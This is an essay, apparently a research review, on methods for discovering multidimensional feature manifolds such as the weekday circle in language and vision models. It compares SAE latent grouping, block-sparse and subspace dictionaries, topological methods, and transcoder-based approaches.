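Bhalla and colleagues try to solve both problems with the Ising model, which physicists invented to describe magnets. In the model, each atom points up or down and influences the others. Here latents take the place of atoms, and each one is on or off.

The first step is to discard the latents' strengths. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if latent $i$ fires on a token and $-1$ if it doesn't. The model then assigns each possible pattern of firing a probability:

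$$p(s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j\right)$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ accounts for how latents $i$ and $j$ affect each other. Since $s_i s_j$ is $+1$ when the two are in the same state and $-1$ when they differ, a positive coupling makes them more likely to match, and a negative one makes them less likely to match.

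With only two latents, the coupling has an exact formula:

$$J = \frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{p(\text{both})\;p(\text{neither})}{p(\text{only first})\;p(\text{only second})}$$

The table applies it to invented latents that each fire on 20% of a set of sentences about weekdays.

| Relationship | Both | Only first | Only second | Neither | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 16% | 16% | 64% | 0 |
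| Usually together | 16% | 4% | 4% | 76% | 1.08 |
| Rarely together | 0.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 60.5% | −0.63 |

With more latents, $J_{ij}$ measures the association that remains once you know the state of all the others. If "Monday" and "invoice" fire together only because both are common in business emails, and a third latent detects such emails, their coupling should be about zero. But a topic that no latent represents could still produce couplings between latents that share no manifold.

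Taking other latents into account also makes it much easier to see that the specific latents in the shattered circle exclude each other, because a general latent like A is among them. Latent A is on for the 700 weekday names. Among those names, independent latents for Monday and Thursday would fire together about 14 times, so observing no joint firings is now informative, and the fitted coupling should be clearly negative.

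Calculating $p(s)$ directly would mean adding up every possible pattern, and even 512 latents have $2^{512}$ of them. Bhalla and colleagues instead choose the fields and couplings that best predict each latent from all the others:

$$P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{others}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-2\left(h_i + \sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij} s_j\right)\right)}$$

A penalty on the couplings limits the number of spurious ones. It also keeps all couplings finite, because two latents that never fire together would otherwise get a coupling of minus infinity.

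The next step is to group strongly coupled latents with the Louvain algorithm, ignoring the signs of the couplings because latents on the same manifold can have either. If a few latents capture a circle, they fire together all the way around it, so their couplings are positive. If the SAE has shattered the circle, each latent fires when the others don't, so the couplings are negative. Dilution produces both signs, because the latents that fire on Monday have positive couplings with one another and negative ones with those that fire only on Thursday.

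Finally, PCA on each group's latent strengths shows whether a few components account for most of the variation, as they should for a low-dimensional shape.

### What the search found

On the artificial data with 48 known manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt all eight types of shape from the groups without labels. That test was favourable to the method because each manifold was present in one of every twelve data points, far more often than weekdays appear in text.

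For the test on a real model, they used one of their smaller SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 latents (about 537 million pairs) and an average of 64 active per token. This search recovered the manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias without labels, each as a separate group of latents.

It also found the new manifold for scientific uncertainty. An unsupervised method should find manifolds like this, since a researcher listing concepts with a natural order could easily leave that one out. But Bhalla and colleagues steered only along the manifolds for temperature and colours, not along this one or the one for political bias, so it is unclear whether the model uses either of the latter two.

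It is also hard to tell how efficient the search was, because Bhalla and colleagues show four successful groups but don't report how many groups had no shape. Engels and colleagues did report how many clusters they had inspected. The weekday circle isn't among the four groups that Bhalla and colleagues show.

### Why did cosine similarity work in one study and fail in another?

Bhalla and colleagues also compared five scores. They used labels to choose the three most relevant latents for each of three manifolds (days, colours and temperature), then scored every pair of the nine. A good score should be high for pairs from the same manifold and low for the rest. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the manifolds best, while cosine similarity and Pearson correlation failed. The paper concludes that latents belong to the same manifold because of when they fire rather than which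 direction they point in.

This seems to contradict the original weekday search. Michaud, one of the researchers behind it, has said that the team found interesting clusters with cosine similarity but not with Jaccard similarity.

In work from a 2024 summer programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped the latents of GPT-2 small by Jaccard similarity and did find the weekdays in order in a ring, as well as a similar cluster for the months.

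| Study | Model | Latents compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 7; Mistral 7B, layer 8 | Large parts of each dictionary | Cosine similarity found days and months; Jaccard similarity found nothing as interesting |
| Clarke and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 0 | Whole dictionary | Jaccard similarity found days and months |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | Nine latents chosen with labels | Ising couplings and conditional co-activation worked; cosine similarity failed |

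The results most likely conflict because the tests used cosine similarity differently. Engels and colleagues needed only a chain of similar neighbours to link Monday to Thursday. Bhalla and colleagues looked at three latents per manifold, which leaves out most of the links in such a chain. Three directions spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine similarity of −0.5 with one another, so they would fail this test even though they lie in the same plane.

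The choice of latents may have made this worse. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhalla and colleagues select latents one at a time, which favours directions that differ from those already chosen. If they picked the nine latents this way, cosine similarity was unlikely to group them together.

Overlap scores also differ. For latents A and B in the example, conditional co-activation can be as high as 1 while Jaccard similarity is only 0.14. Jaccard similarity is low for any pair in which one latent fires much more often than the other, and a diluted manifold is likely to have many such pairs.

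The SAEs may also have divided up their manifolds differently. The larger GPT-2 SAEs that Clarke and colleagues measured had about 30 active latents per token, while the Llama SAE used for the unsupervised search had 64. With more latents active, there should be more overlap for a firing score to detect. Clarke and colleagues also found that clusters of latents that fire together became smaller and rarer as SAEs got wider. They consider this reassuring because it suggests that latents in large SAEs can be understood separately. But it also makes manifolds harder to find, because fewer latents are linked by firing together.

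Their weekday cluster shows how fragile those links can be. Seven of its eight latents each fire on a different day. The eighth fires together with the others when the name of the day has no space in front of it. On its own it looks like another latent for Tuesday, so grouping revealed a role that its label would have hidden. But the cluster probably also depends on this latent, because the other seven would have no overlap without it.

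However, that can't fully explain why Jaccard similarity failed at layer 7. In the online discussion where Michaud reported the failure, another participant noted that the weekday latents at that layer tend to fire on several days, with different strengths. Noise from weak firings is another possible explanation. Clarke and colleagues ignored activations below 1.5 and then removed weak links until no cluster had more than 200 latents, and their result may depend on such choices.

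Settling the matter would require running all these scores on the same SAE with the same clustering method, which nobody seems to have done. Until then, the claim that directions carry no special information about a manifold is too strong, because cosine similarity found two rings in each of two models. The nine-latent comparison shows only that cosine similarity can miss latents that belong together.

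Grouping latents by their firing patterns can also miss some that belong. In Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster for the number words from "two" to "ten". The latent for "one" was missing because it rarely fired with the others, although its direction was the closest of any latent's to that of a probe for number words.

### Looking for shared subspaces

Another way to group decoder directions is to look for planes that contain many of them, rather than comparing directions in pairs. This would group four latents at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° around a circle, whereas a method that links similar directions would leave all four separate because their cosine similarities are 0 or −1.

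*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) used this approach, called k-subspace clustering, on an SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B to look for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, simplices. A model that is unsure which of three situations it is in could represent its degree of belief in each as a point in a triangle. In a small transformer trained on data with five known shapes of this kind, the method recovered all five, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61.

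In Gemma, it produced 13 candidates. Levinson then tested whether a token's position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent did. Five of the 13 passed on tokens near the corners, in the interior, or both. None of the three groups of randomly chosen latents passed.

This is encouraging, but three random groups are a small control. The test may also be too easy to pass near the corners. If three latents detected three separate categories, the three together would probably predict more than any one alone, even if the model had no belief that varied between them. The interior test is more demanding, and four candidates passed it. Steering didn't help much to distinguish real groups from random ones. The best candidate, which seems to represent grammatical person, scored 0.42, but one of the random groups scored 0.36. Levinson calls the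 evidence preliminary.

### Can a program recognise a loop?

Even with a perfect grouping method, someone would still have to look at thousands of plots. Persistent homology, a technique from topology, could in principle automate this inspection.

It starts by linking every pair of points closer than a distance $r$ and filling in the triangle wherever three points are all linked. It then gradually increases $r$. A loop that stays open over a wide range of distances suggests a real hole in the data, while one that soon fills in is probably noise. On the idealised weekday ring, the loop appears when $r$ reaches 0.87, the distance between neighbouring days, and stays open until $r$ reaches 1.95, the distance between days on opposite sides.

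The calculation needs no labels and isn't limited to two dimensions, so it could find a ring whose values nobody has named. But it uses only the distances between the points, so it can't distinguish seven separate states from seven samples of a continuous circle.

*Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, a blog post, applies persistent homology to GPT-2 small. It uses the clustering method of Engels and colleagues, but scores how strongly the first 20 principal components of each group suggest a single loop instead of relying on plots. The post calls the results "underwhelming". Several top-scoring groups seemed to be about the beginnings of truncated texts, and the weekday circle didn't appear. The scores' p-values also mean little because they only rank each group against the others, so about one group in twenty would fall below 0.05 even if none of them had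 a loop.

The failure doesn't show that the topological step is flawed. None of the groups examined for dates and times in the post contained latents for the names of days, so the program had no weekday circle to detect. The post suggests that using a ready-made SAE and a sample of only a million tokens might have caused this. The ready-made SAE is a doubtful explanation, because Engels and colleagues also used one for GPT-2.

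Persistent homology has worked in a simpler setting, where the researchers knew which activations to examine and what shape to expect. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) tracked the most persistent loop in a small network learning modular arithmetic. The loop became far more pronounced just as the network started to solve examples it hadn't seen.

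Detecting a loop also doesn't show what it represents. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) offers a method for matching a loop to one or more variables, but someone has to supply the candidate variables. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a language-model manifold discovered this way, and the method would also miss open curves, such as those for temperature or years.

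### Why the researchers call it a workaround

Bhalla and colleagues call grouping latents after training "a workaround, not a solution", but they consider it the best tool available until SAEs change.

Their main reason is dilution. The paper acknowledges that the mixed couplings of a diluted manifold don't form well-defined communities, so the method is least reliable for the manifolds that most need it. The PCA check can reject a bad group, but it can't recover a latent that the algorithm has assigned to another group.

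They also argue that the problem starts in training, because nothing in an SAE's loss rewards keeping the latents for one manifold together. A grouping method therefore has to infer an organisation that training did not encourage.

Goodfire, where most of the team works, also doubts that processing an SAE's directions after training is the most efficient way to find manifolds, and says it is developing new architectures for this. Its researchers therefore have a stake in replacing SAEs, but their results also give them a reason to try. If it takes a group of latents to represent a manifold, it makes sense to define the groups before training and let the dictionary learn what each should contain.

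## Do dictionaries of subspaces work better?

The problem may be the SAE's one-dimensional entries rather than dictionary learning itself. If each entry were a plane or another small subspace, one entry could represent a whole manifold, and an activation would still be a sum of vectors from a few entries.

In June 2026, researchers at Goodfire published a family of subspace dictionaries called block-sparse featurizers. Fel and colleagues trace the idea to vision researchers who learned small subspaces from natural images in 2000 and statisticians who selected variables in groups in 2006.

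### One block instead of seven latents

A block-sparse featurizer divides its latents into blocks of equal size $b$. For each block $g$, the encoder computes $b$ numbers, which form a short vector $z_g$. The featurizer keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest vectors and sets the others to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the surviving blocks:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{b} z_{g,j}\, d_{g,j}$$

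Only the number of active blocks is limited. Inside an active block, each coefficient can take any value, including a negative one, so the block covers a whole subspace rather than the cone a ReLU would confine it to.

Suppose a block has two coordinates, and its directions are the axes of the idealised weekday plane. The table compares this block with an SAE that has one latent for each day.

| | Seven latents | One block |
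|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | 7 | 2 |
| Code for Monday | Monday's latent at 1, the rest at 0 | (1, 0) |
| Code for Thursday | Thursday's latent at 1, the rest at 0 | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Distance between the codes for Monday and Tuesday | 1.41 | 0.87 |
| Distance between the codes for Monday and Thursday | 1.41 | 1.95 |

The seven latents put every pair of days the same distance apart, so only the decoder directions preserve the calendar order, whereas the block's code contains that order. The block's codes for the seven days all have length 1, so the block is equally likely to be selected for any day. If the text leaves the day unclear and the activation moves towards the centre of the ring, the code gets shorter but keeps its angle.

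The block also removes the reason to split up the circle. If the penalty applies to the length of a block's code, the penalty with a single block is exactly 1 everywhere on the circle, and adding a second block for Thursday would not reduce it.

A real weekday block would probably need a third coordinate, for the component that all seven days have in common.

Fel and colleagues built three versions. The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately. The Grassmannian version requires the directions within a block to be perpendicular and uses the same directions to encode and decode. The group lasso version shortens every block's code by a threshold $\theta$ and penalises the total length, rather than fixing $k$. With $\theta = 0.2$, a code of length 1 shrinks to 0.8 and keeps its angle, while a code of length 0.1 becomes zero.

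### Can blocks recover known shapes?

In the artificial test where a TopK SAE recovered about 53% of the variance of each component, the three block-sparse versions recovered 93 to 97%, close to the best possible score of 99%. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that blocks still did better when the SAE could use as many of its best directions as a block has, instead of one.

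The test favours blocks, though, because the researchers made the data by adding up points from low-dimensional shapes, exactly as the method assumes. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), who did not develop the method, ran a better check in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They used 128 features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes, in 128 dimensions, with four present at a time. They also grouped the SAE's latents after training, as a researcher would in practice.

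| Method | Variance recovered, independent features | Variance recovered, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, best grouping method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping afterwards closes much of the gap when the features are independent. It does worse when features tend to occur together, as they do in text, so the right-hand column is more relevant.

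However, the blocks sometimes failed to capture a whole curved shape, even in conditions that should have suited them. Jerpelea and Ananthram allowed exactly as many active blocks as there were features present, and made each block big enough for the largest shape. The shapes that split were usually divided between two blocks that covered nearly perpendicular parts. Which shapes split depended on the random starting point, and every shape fitted into one block in at least one of ten runs.

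When Jerpelea and Ananthram allowed eight active blocks instead of four, every feature split. This is a serious problem for real models, where nobody knows how many features are present at a time. They reduced the splitting by making overlapping blocks compete, so that only one could be active on a given input. This raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90% on the correlated data, but they haven't explained why the splitting happens.

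### Shorter descriptions

A real model has no known shapes to recover, so Fel and colleagues instead asked how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. The total includes the bits for the list of active blocks, the numbers inside them, and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

Blocks save most on the list. Naming which $k$ of $G$ blocks are active takes

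$$\log_2 \binom{G}{k}$$

bits. For example, an SAE with 32,768 latents, 64 of them active, needs about 664 bits for its list. If the same latents form 8,192 blocks of four, with 16 active, the list takes about 164 bits. Both codes contain 64 numbers, but the blocks can't choose those numbers' directions as freely, so they save bits overall only if the directions in a block really do belong together.

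Dictionaries of subspaces apparently do work better in DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. Fel and colleagues fixed the accuracy at 80% of the variance because the model could still classify and segment images almost as well with activations degraded to that level, though estimating depth needed about 90%. At every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and blocks of two to four dimensions did best. The single-direction baseline was the same design with $b = 1$, so the comparison isolates the effect of block size but doesn't show how blocks would compare with the best available SAE.

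### How many dimensions does a concept have?

Fel and colleagues also gave each block up to 16 dimensions and measured how many it used. Their measure, the stable rank, is the total variance of a block's codes divided by the variance along the direction in which they vary most. It ranges from 1, for a block that uses only one direction, to 16, for a block that uses all 16 equally. The average levelled off at about 3, so they conclude that a typical concept in DINOv3 has two to four dimensions.

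I would treat this as a rough lower estimate of how many dimensions a block uses, because the stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. It also describes blocks, which need not match concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three separate straight-line features sharing one three-dimensional block, which could score 3 without containing any multidimensional concept. However, if merging were the whole explanation, we would expect 16-dimensional blocks to combine more features and score higher.

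The figure may also be specific to images. Fel and colleagues suggest that it reflects the three-dimensional scenes in images, and they limit their claim that most concepts are multidimensional to "vision models, at least".

### The curve detectors again

The clearest example of a manifold in one block comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with curve neurons like those Olah and Batson discussed. Later work with SAEs found more curve detectors in the gaps between those neurons.

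Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks and showed the network artificial curves at every angle. A single block stayed active all the way round. As the curve turned, the block's output traced a closed loop, which they split into waves:

- The wave that repeats every 360° has 59% of the variance and gives the curve's full orientation.
- The wave that repeats every 180° has 18%, and is the same for a curve and its half-turn.
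- The wave that repeats every 120° has 12%.

The 180° wave explains why some curve neurons respond to two opposite orientations, as earlier work observed. The loop also shows how the stable rank can understate the number of dimensions a shape occupies. Each wave lies in a plane, so the three waves need six dimensions. If each wave's variance is split evenly between two axes, the strongest axis has 29.5% of the total variance, and the stable rank is about 3.4.

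Fel and colleagues say that the separate SAE latents for different angles are an artifact of the SAE rather than a property of the network. The block is a more compact description, but the activity of ten neurons that each respond to a different range of angles would also trace a closed loop as the angle changed, and narrower ranges would make the faster waves stronger. The loop and the set of detectors can therefore be two descriptions of the same activity. Deciding whether the network treats orientation as one continuous quantity would require an intervention.

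They did intervene in SDXL, a model that generates images. Moving the activation within a block for pretzels produced pretzels with different twists and knots. The activations didn't fill the block evenly, so for some of these experiments the researchers first had to fit a grid to the region where real activations lay.

### Subspaces in GPT-2 and Mistral

All of these results for real networks come from models that process or generate images. Jerpelea and Ananthram also used vision models, and found that most features were split among several blocks. No one at Goodfire seems to have published a block-sparse featurizer for a language model by early December 2026. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be the wrong assumption for language, where the structure may be hierarchical, overlap, or unfold over time.

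The closest test on language models used Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). They developed it in response to their proof that a dictionary of single directions may need to be exponentially large. Like the vanilla featurizer, SASA keeps the groups of latents with the longest codes. It also has a penalty that shrinks directions a group hardly uses, so groups can have different numbers of dimensions.

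Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, in an idealised case with one feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution uses a single group, which spans exactly the feature's subspace. The proof doesn't cover several features added together, so we need the experiments to tell whether SASA works on real activations.

SASA was trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 small with 4,096 groups of six latents, 20 of them active at a time. Three ordinary SAE designs had the same number of decoder directions, training tokens and active latents as SASA. The table compares SASA with the best of the three on each measure.

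| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Predicting activity from a description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption happens when the latent for a general feature fails to fire because a more specific latent fires instead. A latent for weekdays might fire on every weekday except Tuesday because Tuesday has its own latent. The comparison for concept families favours SASA because it counts each group of six latents as one unit. The first-letter test scores individual latents in both methods, and SASA's advantage there depends on the settings. With 60 active latents instead of 120, one of the ordinary designs did slightly better.

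The fourth row is the most relevant to manifolds. Dalili and Mahdavi chose the units that best detected a family such as weekdays, then tested whether those units' activity also revealed which day it was. Both methods could use at most six numbers. The best ordinary SAE needed up to 24 latents to match SASA's result with one group of six.

SASA's reconstructions lose 1.3% of the model's predictive performance on this scale, about four times the 0.3% lost by the ordinary SAE's. SASA's groups are also harder to describe in words, perhaps because each one covers several related things.

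In Mistral 7B, SASA preserved the model's predictions slightly better than the SAE of Engels and colleagues, with half as many decoder directions and half the training data. That SAE is an older design, so this doesn't show that the disadvantage disappears in larger models.

The Mistral version also represented the months mostly with two SASA groups, which made up 67% of the relevant activity, compared with 28% for the SAE's 12 main latents. Within the main group, the averages for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order. This is the best evidence so far that a dictionary can capture a language model's whole circle in a single group, although the researchers found the group by looking for units that respond to the names of months.

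They then tested whether Mistral uses these groups. After "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", the model normally assigns 90% of the probability to names of days. Removing the part of Monday's activation that lay in the weekday group's subspace reduced this to 45%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. In the opposite experiment, they replaced Monday with an unrelated noun and added the group's average vector for weekdays at twice its natural size, which raised the probability of a day from 5% to 80%.

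So the group affects whether Mistral names a day at all. But the experiments didn't test the manifold, because they used an average vector, which is only one direction, and added up the probabilities of all seven days. A test would move the code from Monday's place in the group to Thursday's and check whether the prediction changes to match, as Engels and colleagues did with the plane from their SAE.

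### Regions and squares

Other researchers have given up the single direction in different ways. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used mixtures of factor analysers, a statistical method from the 1990s. It divides the activation space into regions, each with a centre $\mu_k$ and a few directions $W_k$ along which activations in that region vary:

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

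They trained versions with up to 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Moving activations towards a region's centre usually steered the models better than SAE latents did, with about twice the median score on Gemma. The method also beat SAEs at finding the part of an activation that represents, for example, a city's continent. But the centres alone did just as well in that test, so the improvement came from the regions, not the subspaces.

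Regions have two drawbacks for finding whole manifolds. A region describes the whole activation, while the weekday circle is only one of the terms that add up to it. On the artificial data of Fel and colleagues, the method recovered 38% of each component's variance. Adding up the subspaces instead of averaging over regions raised this to 88%. Regions also divide up large concepts, much as SAE latents do. Shafran and colleagues found that emotions, for example, were spread over several neighbouring regions.

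SMixAE, another 2026 design for finding manifolds in language models, recovered 71% on the same data. Its units have several dimensions, but a ReLU prevents negative values. When Fel and colleagues allowed negative values and selected whole blocks, the score rose to 85%. The two repairs suggest that selecting whole subspaces and adding them together matters more than the details of any one design.

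Bilinear autoencoders, the subject of *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), use squares. An ordinary latent computes one dot product, while a bilinear latent can add up the squares of several. With two perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ in the weekday plane, it computes

$$(a \cdot x)^2 + (b \cdot x)^2$$

This is 1 for every day on the idealised ring, so one latent can detect the whole circle. Its value doesn't identify the day, but we can recover it by projecting the activation onto $a$ and $b$, which are part of the latent's weights.

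Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, trained such autoencoders on activations from a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. Latents that combined several directions reconstructed the activations better than latents with one direction. Some of the combined latents had a clear internal arrangement. For example, one separated uses of "in" before a time from uses before a place.

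Five dimensions captured most of these latents well, but the researchers had limited how many directions a latent could combine. Without that limit, the latents spread over far more dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore partly reflects the design, as it may in DINOv3.

Different training runs also gave different latents. Individual latents agreed by 15 to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, while the overall space they covered agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Two autoencoders can cover nearly the same space without finding the same manifolds within it. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

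### Who chooses the size of a block?

Researchers have to set the block size before training, without knowing the dimensions of the features. Blocks that are too small split a shape, and blocks that are too large can merge several features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, hoping that each feature would settle in a block of the right size. None of their four selection rules worked. Features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there, even though a correct assignment would have had a lower loss.

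SASA's penalty on unneeded directions partly solves the problem. On artificial data, it reduced the number of dimensions that groups used for one-dimensional features from an average of 7.1 to 4.2, which is still about four times as many as needed. Group size also involved a trade-off on GPT-2. With 30 active latents and a smaller dictionary, groups of two had about half as much absorption as groups of six on first letters, but more than twice as much on concept families.

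There may be no correct block size, as Llama's representation of numbers illustrates. The model's six number circles take up 11 dimensions in total, because one of them is only a line. A single number would activate six two-dimensional blocks but only one 11-dimensional block, so a limit on active blocks would favour the larger blocks. Whether the dictionary seemed to contain one manifold or six would depend on the block size chosen beforehand.

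### A subspace is not yet a shape

Even a block of the right size identifies only the flat space a manifold lies in. A plane could contain a ring, a line, seven clusters or a shapeless cloud, and the block would fit each equally well. The axes inside a block are also arbitrary, since rotating them changes neither the length of the code nor the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore run PCA on each block's output and inspect the result, much as people already do with groups of SAE latents.

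One group in Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionary responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own part of a six-dimensional space. To display the months as a circle, the researchers fitted a projection that moved them towards evenly spaced points in calendar order. A linear map from six dimensions has a lot of freedom to arrange twelve points, so the picture is weak evidence that the group contains a ring. Groups like this can still take a lot of work to interpret, and Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that they often need manual inspection.

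Blocks should still make the search easier, because researchers don't have to guess which latents belong together. They could rank the blocks by Engels and colleagues' irreducibility scores and use persistent homology to look for loops in each one. No one seems to have published results from either method on a dictionary of subspaces for a language model.

These dictionaries are also trained only on activations, not on what later layers do with them. A block for weekdays and a block for numbers could reconstruct Llama's activations equally well, even though the model uses the numbers for calendar arithmetic.

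## Would it be better to start from circuits?

Researchers could first find out what a model computes and then identify which directions or shapes that computation uses, instead of training a dictionary on activations alone.

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argue that the starting point matters a great deal. They expect any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Features of the activations describe the activations compactly, for example in as few bits as possible. Features of the model are the ones its computations use, and the right set makes the graph of causes and effects inside the model simplest.

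### A curve that the model ignores

Suppose a small model takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and handles them separately. In the training data, the points $(x, y)$ all lie on a complicated curve, but nothing in the model depends on this. The activations will still lie on a curve because they are a transformation of the inputs, and anyone who plots them will find a manifold.

The false manifold can look convincing if the curve is a circle. Suppose every data point satisfies $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ and the model computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$. The circle is irreducible by the definition of Engels and colleagues, and an SAE would cut it into arcs. Steering would also seem to confirm the manifold. Moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) along the arc takes the output from 1 up to 1.41 and back to 1, as real inputs between those points would. Moving in a straight line keeps the output at 1. The curved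 path therefore reproduces natural behaviour better, although the model never uses the circle.

A better test uses inputs off the circle. At (1, 1), a combination that never occurs in the data, the output is 2, the sum of what $x$ and $y$ contribute separately.

The weekday circle isn't this extreme, even if text statistics produced it, because changing its coordinates changes Mistral's answers. Still, the example shows that successful steering along a curve is weak evidence that a model treats the curve as a unit.

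### 500 pieces or 100 directions

A model can also use a curve but divide it differently from an SAE. The Apollo researchers imagine a curve winding through ten dimensions. An SAE might divide it into 500 tiny segments, one for each latent, while the model treats the curve as 100 directions, spaced widely over most of it and closely in a few places that matter for later computation.

In an invented example, the curve is a circle and the model has 100 directions along it, 60 of them in one important tenth. Those 60 are 0.6° apart, and the other 40 are 8.1° apart. An SAE with 500 evenly spaced latents has one every 0.72°. That gives it 50 latents for the 60 directions in the important tenth, which is slightly too coarse. It has 450 latents for the other 40 directions, so most of its distinctions there don't correspond to any in the model. Adding latents would lower the reconstruction error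 further but wouldn't show where the model's own divisions are.

Something like the 500 pieces occurs in practice. The researchers report that SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2 small's first layer cut up the curve of token positions this way. To find the model's own divisions, you have to look at what later layers do, as Gupta and colleagues did when they measured sensitivity between the weekdays.

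A curve can even be a by-product of computing something else. In another of the Apollo examples, ten neurons together approximate $x^2$. As $x$ varies, their activations trace a path through ten dimensions, but the next layer uses only the direction in which they add up to $x^2$. An SAE still has to reconstruct the whole path. Bushnaq concludes more generally, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that the features a model uses don't need to form a dictionary for its activations.

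### What readers replied

Several readers accepted the examples but thought the title went too far. One pointed out that a layer's activations are fairly simple and contain everything the model needs for its prediction, which makes them a good place to start. The Apollo researchers agreed that they had no conclusive argument and said this was why the title includes "may be".

Others suggested decomposing the activations first and then testing the features by steering. The reply was that steering can show that a direction has an effect, but a direction merely close to the model's real feature would have much the same effect. It is also unclear what the output should be after an intervention, so there is no exact standard to compare it with.

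One reader and the researchers disagreed about whether a wrong division does any harm. For example, an SAE might have one latent for "red square" where the model has separate features for red and square. The reader argued that you would still learn that the model represents both, and could work out the rest from later layers. The researchers replied that the same defence works for raw neurons, which describe the activations perfectly. In their view, working out the model's features from later layers is the whole job of a decomposition. The reader answered that people can understand many SAE latents but not raw neurons, so an SAE has done part of the job.

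That is a good answer if you want to know which concepts a model represents. It is less good for manifolds, because seven latents for the days show that the model represents weekdays, but the dispute is about how it arranges and uses them.

Another reader warned against looking only at the computation. The same weights could be harmless on one kind of input and dangerous on another, so you can't judge a classifier that separates A from B until you know what A and B are. Even with a complete description of a circuit, you would need data to interpret its parts.

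### Transcoders

A transcoder is trained to reproduce one step of the model's computation. It has the same parts as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

This makes it easy to follow one latent's effect on another. An active latent $i$, with strength $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, adds $f_i d_i$ to the residual stream. A latent $j$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector, $e_j$, so the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

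$$f_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

if we ignore attention and rescaling between layers. Only $f_i$ depends on the input, and $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the same for every text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

A transcoder can still divide a curve in the wrong places. A reader of the Apollo post gave the example of an MLP that only rotates a plane, with data that lie on a curve in that plane. A transcoder could cut the curve into pieces and map each piece to its rotated counterpart, even though the MLP applies the same rotation to the whole curve. The Apollo researchers agreed that standard transcoders have this problem.

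Transcoders can also learn mechanisms that the model lacks. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a latent that activated on that point and produced its output, although the layer processes that point like any other. Training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output largely fixed this, because the Jacobian shows which inputs each output depends on.

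Olah worries more about such false mechanisms than about the splitting of manifolds. A description that splits a manifold into many latents may still be accurate, even if it is harder to understand than it needs to be.

### Transcoders that span layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has latents that read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Successive layers often strengthen the same feature, and a CLT can represent this with one latent instead of a chain of near-copies.

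The same freedom lets a CLT skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* built a two-layer network that decides whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The network's first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A CLT trained on this network with enough pressure towards sparsity reproduced every output without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents activated on whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly.

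The loss encourages this because it heavily penalizes activating a new latent but barely penalizes an active latent for writing to another layer. There are signs of the same effect in GPT-2 small, where a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. Transcoders trained jointly but without cross-layer connections had similar numbers of active latents in every layer. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits.

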